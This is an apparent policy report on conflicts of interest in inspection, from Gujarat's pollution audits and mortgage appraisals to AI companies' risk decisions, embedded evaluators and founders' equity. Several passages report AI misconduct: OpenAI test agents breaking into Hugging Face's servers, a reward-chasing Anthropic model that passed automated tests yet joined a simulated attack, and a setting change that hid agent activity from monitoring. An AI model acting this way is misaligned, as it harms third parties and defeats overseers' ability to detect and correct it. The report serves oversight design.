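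### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that some parts would fail alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without repeat checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be lenient even if they were paid from a central pool and some of their work was checked. If auditors were assigned at random but their fees weren't set, the price might be too low to pay for the measurements.

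At plants under the new system, reported pollution fell from season to season during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the accuracy bonuses began. It stayed flat at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. However, the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed them how their 2009 readings would have scored, which may have convinced some that the checks were real. Reported pollution was already higher under the new system than at the other plants in 2009, so the first three changes had some effect without the bonuses.

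### Gujarat after the experiment

The board's leaders approved a reformed scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant. The board was still assigning auditors this way in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

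Who pays is less clear. A grant report reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants, says that Gujarat introduced central payment, while J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed cost. Both would be true if plants paid a fixed fee into a central fund. Even if a plant pays its auditor directly, it has much less power over her when it can't choose her or change the fee. 3ie's list of the approved changes includes random assignment, set fees and repeat checks by academics, but no bonus for accuracy.

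*Other important issues*, a chapter of the national auditor CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found serious weaknesses in 26 audit reports for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six reports estimated total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The reports were also not public, so outsiders couldn't check them. The state government replied that legal limits apply to concentrations rather than totals, which answers only the criticism about the estimates.

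CAG did not measure how many "compliant" readings were false, and readings taken on different days can differ without anyone having falsified them. No study seems to have repeated the 2010 comparison since the reform, so nobody knows whether auditors in the permanent scheme are as accurate as those in the experiment. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade if, for example, the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

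### Appraisers and the loan officers who hired them

American regulators changed who could choose the inspector in the mortgage market. Before a bank lends money to buy a house, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and the bank will lend 80% of the appraised value. If the appraiser values the house at $300,000, the loan is $240,000. If she values it at $270,000, the loan shrinks to $216,000, and the buyer must find another $24,000 or give up the house. If the buyer gives up, the loan officer may lose a commission, so he has reason to hire an appraiser who rarely values a house below the agreed price. Before the 2008 financial crisis, few appraisals were below that price.

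In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed on a Home Valuation Code of Conduct with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many mortgages from lenders. From 1 May 2009, the code stopped loan officers from choosing appraisers. The Dodd-Frank Act replaced the code in 2010 but kept its rules, according to Bloomberg View's *Guess Whats Holding Back Housing* (2015).

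*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* used data on both approved and rejected mortgage applications, so it included valuations that may have stopped a loan. After the code took effect, appraisers were less likely to inflate valuations, but valuations were still too high on average. Valuations below the agreed price became significantly more common. Appraisers may have felt free to be honest, or some may have become too cautious while house prices were falling.

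*Appraisal inflation* (Shi and Zhang, 2015) examined refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces one mortgage with another. Valuations are easier to inflate in refinancing because there is no sale price to compare them with. The paper compared loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the code covered, with loans it did not cover. Among loans made after May 2009, the covered ones had lower default rates. The study has a control group, but defaults are an indirect measure of honest valuations. Lenders were also tightening their other standards during the crisis, and if they did so more for the covered loans, the comparison overstates the code's effect.

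The code had side effects. In a 2009 survey by the National Association of Realtors, about 76% of the estate agents who answered said that appraisals were taking longer (National Mortgage Professional, *NAR survey concludes*, 2009). Only 3,600 of the roughly 40,000 agents surveyed replied, and those with complaints were probably more likely to do so. Agents also had a reason to object to stricter appraisals, since they earn nothing when a sale falls through. But stricter appraisals did stop some buyers from getting a mortgage, and the safeguard, though aimed at lenders, harmed buyers whose house really was worth the price.

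Under the code, lenders still had an interest in making the loan, and appraisers still needed work from lenders, even if a different employee now placed the order. This may be why appraisal inflation fell but didn't disappear.

### Credit ratings that the issuer pays for

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate how likely the companies are to repay investors. The agencies used to charge investors instead. Moody's began charging the companies in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years companies paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

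*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds from those years. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors. After it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, where a generous rating was most valuable. This pattern is hard to explain as a general shift in S&P's standards. But the study measured the effect of creating the conflict, and removing it now might not reverse that effect.

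A later study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests the same thing. It compared ratings from an agency paid by investors with ratings from one paid by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Despite this evidence, US authorities still let companies pay the agencies that rated them. A 2008 agreement between Cuomo and the agencies required companies to pay up front, which made it harder to withhold the fee after seeing a disappointing rating, but companies could still choose which agency to hire. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new bundles of loans, an idea similar to Gujarat's random assignment. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never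 set up the board.

### What made the Gujarat result possible

Anyone with the right instrument could check the auditors' work, and the colleges did so by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets within days. A house's value can't be measured that exactly, and a credit rating, like an outside evaluator's verdict on an AI model, is partly a forecast that may take years to prove wrong. Random assignment could still remove a rater's fear of losing a client, but it would be much harder to tell which raters deserved a bonus.

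The money also came from the researchers, who raised it and had no interest in whether a particular plant passed. The fee was nearly twice the usual price, so auditors offered to do more work than the researchers could give them. A permanent scheme needs an independent administrator and steady funding that the inspected companies can't withdraw. It may also need longer assignments for complicated work. Duflo and colleagues point out that an accountant has to learn a company's books, so changing auditors every year is expensive.

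India's national government has adopted only part of this model. Its 2025 rules create a body to certify and monitor environmental auditors, and forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they inspect. But companies may still hire and pay their own auditors, and the rules don't address the conflict of interest this creates, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, a policy group, warned that the new body could give in to pressure from industry or government.

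Finally, plants in Gujarat had reason to think that the state pollution board would act on a bad report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the study. That threat is harder to maintain as the number of plants grows. CAG reports that the number of permits the board had granted under three main pollution laws more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, while the number of samples it collected each year rose by only a quarter. Nearly half of the approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, according to Mongabay India.

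## Who judges model risk at AI companies, and with what stake

AI companies mostly judge their own products, whereas auditors in Gujarat reported to a state board that could cut off a factory's electricity. A risk decision is a company's judgment on whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The company's staff gather the evidence, and its executives normally decide. Outside evaluators have started to examine some of that evidence, but the companies choose them and negotiate the terms of their work.

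### Who makes the decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes these decisions under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework first published in 2023. In the May 2025 version, the company committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had taken over as officer in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish.

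Later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave more people a say. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Trust is a panel of five people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Anthropic (2026) lists each revision with its reasons.

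Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated then decided. The board oversaw this through its Safety and Security Committee and could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relied on internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model approached a dangerous capability.

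### What the decision makers own

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Each of its seven co-founders holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options and other awards, according to prospectus figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about $20 billion each at the offer price. Outsiders know much less about everyone else's holdings.

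| Group | Part in risk decisions | What is public about its stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | Include the chief executive and, in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer | About $20 billion of shares each |
| Anthropic's other staff | Test models and build safeguards | Many hold shares, but individual holdings are mostly private |
| Anthropic's trustees | Elect most directors and approve some decisions | No financial stake |
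| OpenAI's leaders and staff | Test, advise and decide | Many staff hold shares in an unlisted company; Altman received none in the 2025 restructuring |
| Google DeepMind's staff | Test models and sit on the councils | Pay partly in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company |

Suppose Kaplan thinks a new model needs three more months of safety work, and that the delay would cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. His 242 million shares would lose about $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. His personal loss would therefore be about $400 million, still more than almost any expert in the earlier sections stood to lose. He may also care what the charities could have done with the other $1.6 billion.

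Shares can also make an executive more careful, since a serious accident would lower their price. But a shareholder can't lose more than her shares are worth, while the public could lose far more. Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

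None of the three companies seems to have published a rule requiring people to sell their shares, or step aside because of them, before taking part in a risk decision. For now, Anthropic's listing arrangements instead restrict selling. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), or a little over 1% of their holdings. They must keep most of the rest for up to a year. Most other holders face selling restrictions for up to 180 days, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

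Anthropic's trustees are the clearest example of people with formal power and no financial stake. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which states that they hold no financial interest in the company. They were slow to use their power. The Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors (Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

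The trustees' power also has limits. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees get their votes on such matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, an unusual arrangement that gives more say to people with less to gain. Still, on his reading, shareholders could remove a check that depends on trustees who own no shares.

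OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Until it lists, its staff would find it harder to sell their shares, even if a rule required them to. The wealth of Google DeepMind's staff depends less on any one model, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. But Google also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so it gains when a competitor's models do well.

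### Thresholds that changed

Much like a registered outcome in a drug trial, a written threshold constrains a company only if the company can't quietly change it after seeing the result. Anthropic keeps dated versions of its policy online, most with the changes marked, so outsiders can check whether a threshold has changed.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of precautions by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then its policy contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The promise's removal wasn't noted on the main page listing the policy's versions, but it was visible in a linked document with the changes marked.

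Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed the third-level security standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to guard against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change made the standard easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it, though that doesn't show that the old standard was sensible.

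Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company that misses a deadline can easily find a good reason to relax it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Earlier versions of the policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry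 should do, and doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues against one careful developer pausing while others carry on, because the least careful would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right, but a company with billions at stake would also prefer its conclusion, and nobody outside the company can tell how much that preference mattered.

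The new thresholds leave a lot to judgment. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. If better chips and methods normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in one year. To apply the second test, Anthropic must estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also wrote that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders have little to check its later choices against, unlike with a drug trial whose outcomes were registered precisely.

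Some revisions made the policy stricter or clearer. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave the Trust its power over reviewers and clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat.

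OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. Because the failure was public, the company had a commercial reason to tighten them.

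An outside reviewer can at least test whether a company's reasoning holds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and such answers generally unreliable. METR's objection to the argument was not a finding that the risk was high.

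### Anthropic's three tiers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Amodei called for such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest.

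| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic staff may talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

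Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator in the lowest tier can't meet the last condition. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid annoying the company.

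Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank doesn't pick them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its programme. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models work against the company's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

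Apollo has published the most complete terms. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
| Internal systems | Roughly what risk assessment staff can see | Material relevant to the claims, for agreed models and periods |
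| Talking to staff | As a colleague would, outside the restricted topics | Only staff OpenAI has authorised |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions |

OpenAI agreed not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs don't show whether this is true and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined a request and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it also gives the company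 some control over the evidence that an evaluator is least likely to find in documents.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

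METR's work at OpenAI is less restricted than Apollo's in one respect. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to do next.

### Who chooses and who pays

In both programmes the company picks the evaluator, as the factories did in Gujarat before the reform. The companies have said little publicly about fees. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

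Some evaluators have larger interests in the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Faculty's employees may never meet those consultants, but their parent company still has a business interest in Anthropic, just as investment banks wanted business from clients their analysts may never have met. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

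Goodfire is also in an awkward position, because its client OpenAI has considered buying it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI is still a possible buyer. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work there looks more like consulting than auditing.

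Evaluators had tried to settle such questions beforehand. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies also allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access.

Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the Reuters report didn't accurately describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their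 own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

An evaluator can feel pressure even without a fee. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who worried about losing a client, METR and Redwood worried that developers would stop letting outsiders in, which a rule about payment would not change.

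### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In early October OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had mishandled sensitive information, some of it connected to work with an outside organisation that analyses AI models (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*).

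Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company said it fired him for communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The three fired researchers said in an open letter that he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

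OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which doesn't explain what the breach was, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

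### The White House accord and state law

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four measures, but it doesn't specify how evaluators should work or prevent companies from choosing their own assessors or limiting what they see. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as helping to meet its commitments under the accord.

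State laws set requirements for AI companies but few for the third parties that assess them. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require those third parties to be financially independent. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California model.

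California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement. He alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents to people it didn't choose, but only after the harm that prompted the suit.

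## Applying the tested safeguards to AI companies' risk decisions

Nobody seems to have measured how conflict-of-interest safeguards affect AI companies' risk decisions, so any claim about what would work there is an inference from other fields. Four conditions probably helped the safeguards that worked elsewhere. Someone could check the judgment against a fact, as engineering colleges did when they remeasured pollution in Gujarat. Enough experts without a financial stake were available. Someone could punish misconduct, as regulators did at the sanctioned banks. The check also came early enough to change the outcome.

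The table gives a rough judgment, also an inference, of how far each condition would hold for six safeguards at an AI company.

| Safeguard | A fact to check against | Enough unconflicted experts | Power to punish | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge test thresholds with an outsider before training | Yes, on whether the company kept to them | Yes, it needs few people | Only if a law or contract backs the filing | Yes |
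| Show danger tests first to people without shares | Partly, since others can rerun the tests | Probably | Weak | Yes, if tests run during training |
| Keep large shareholders out of release votes | Rarely | Doubtful inside the company | The board, in principle | Tight |
| Make decision makers sell | Yes, on whether they sold | Yes, for a few posts | The company, by contract | No, sales can take a year or more |
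| Separate safety pay from launches and valuation | Yes, on pay, but not on judgment | Yes | The company itself | Slow, because staff keep old shares |
| Assign and pay evaluators from a common pool | Yes, for narrow technical claims | Scarce | Needs a law | Tight |

### Thresholds lodged before training

Before training a model, a company could give an outsider a dated list of the tests it will run, the score that counts as dangerous and what it will do if the model reaches that score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this for outside audits, with the questions, measures and success criteria fixed before anyone knows the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators compete for work by submitting plans,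 and earn their fee only if they follow the plan or document and justify any changes.

Both proposals bind the evaluator, but they could be extended to bind the company to its own thresholds, with trial registration as a model. A promise to test for "serious cyber capability" would restrict the company about as little as registering "health outcomes" restricts an economist. A promise to delay release if the model completes 30% of 40 named tasks would restrict it much more.

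A precise threshold is useless if the test is bad. Anthropic had a model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that had learned to chase rewards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic had filed a threshold based only on those tests, the model would presumably have passed. The company therefore needs to be able to add tests partway through. A sensible rule would let it add tests or tighten a threshold freely, but loosen one only with a published explanation and the outsider's agreement.

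### Results that shareholders see last

The sponsor of a drug trial can wait years for the results, but an AI company's engineers need test results to steer the training. A company could still withhold the results of tests for dangerous abilities from them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' consent, to stop companies from training models to pass the tests. The same promise would let people without shares interpret the results before anyone with shares could argue about them.

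Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can give evaluators access to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, much as it gives customers access to finished models. The tests can then run alongside training without delaying the release. The evaluators would need permission to break the silence in an emergency, for example if a checkpoint tried to escape its test environment.

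### Recusal and the sale of shares

Proposals on equity mostly concern outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that anyone who holds such shares, or whose immediate relative does, must step aside.

If a company extended recusal to its own release votes, it might have few people left to vote. At a company that has grown quickly and pays partly in shares, excluding everyone whose shares are worth more than a year's salary could remove the chief executive and most of the senior researchers. Outside directors or trustees without shares could vote instead, but they would depend on the people they replaced to explain the evidence. The people excluded could still present the evidence and answer questions,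 as NICE lets some conflicted members do, provided that someone without shares had checked it first.

Ownership can also affect the people who appoint the decision makers. After OpenAI's restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation's directors may own nothing themselves, but the foundation has more to spend when the company's value rises.

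A vote by unconflicted people also has to remain in force. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* People still dispute the reasons for the dismissal, but the episode suggests that investors and staff can reverse a decision they had no formal vote on.

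Selling their shares would remove employees' financial stake, but many can't sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private AI companies have trouble selling at short notice. OpenAI's staff still have that problem, and a blind trust would help little until the trustee sold the shares.

Selling shares also creates a problem, because an executive who sells just after seeing worrying test results may be trading on inside information. She could avoid this by fixing the dates and amounts of her sales months ahead, much as the Federal Reserve requires its officials to give 45 days' notice of trades. It may be simplest to start with a few posts, such as the officer who signs off on safeguards, and fill them with people who agree to own no shares in the company. They might still own a tiny stake through an index fund. If the officer had $500,000 in a fund with 2% of its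 assets in the company, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the officer $1,000.

### The case for keeping insiders involved

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the people who understand the systems best. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said that some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and many other experts hold shares in AI companies. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit while someone else leads it. Charnock and colleagues also think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone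 who has ever had a connection with an AI company.

Shareholders also don't always favour speed.

- Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, still holds shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. Asked at Stanford why he hadn't given them up, he said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.
- Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving AI (Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*).
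- Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a political group that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, as Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

These cases show that people can hold shares and still argue for caution, but not how common this is, because employees whose shares had made them less cautious would have no reason to announce it and might not be aware of it.

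A different financial stake could even improve judgment. An insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money if it underestimates the risk, so Brundage and colleagues think auditors paid by insurers would have better incentives. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that AI accidents could be global and systemic, which makes them much harder to insure than car crashes. An insurer also can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, so it probably has too little incentive to guard against the disasters that would harm the public most.

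### Pay for safety staff

The sanctioned banks could not base an analyst's pay on banking revenue. Under a similar rule, an AI company would not give safety staff bonuses for launches, would give product managers no say in safety staff's performance reviews or budgets, and would pay safety staff in cash or a diversified fund instead of company shares.

Paying safety researchers in cash instead of shares would reduce their conflict of interest slowly. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year, half of it in shares, and already owns $3 million of shares. If a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $20,000 on this year's award and $300,000 on the shares she already owned. Paying her in cash from now on would remove only about 6% of that loss. The full effect would come as new staff replaced old ones, which is also how the last of the bias disappeared at the sanctioned banks.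 Like the star analysts, some good researchers might leave for jobs that still paid in shares.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for outside evaluators, borrowed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on company accounts. Evaluators could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also shouldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying for failures could bias them in the other direction.

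### A common pool for evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Their example is a levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, at which each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period.

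The plan's main weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry group, would start the fund, and contributions would be voluntary. A company that disliked the assessments could stop paying, and the Forum supports outside assessment only "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for later payments.

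Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make the fees compulsory by law, like those that finance the US regulator of company auditors. Their version also resembles the Gujarat scheme in other ways. A committee would choose among qualified bidders, and a company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of skill but couldn't pick one. The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages, whatever the findings. It would also hold a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could block.

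Those repeat checks would work best on narrow claims. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring system missed it. A second team could make the same change and check whether the system still missed the activity. The Gujarat result applies better to claims like this than to the overall verdict on a model, which is partly a forecast.

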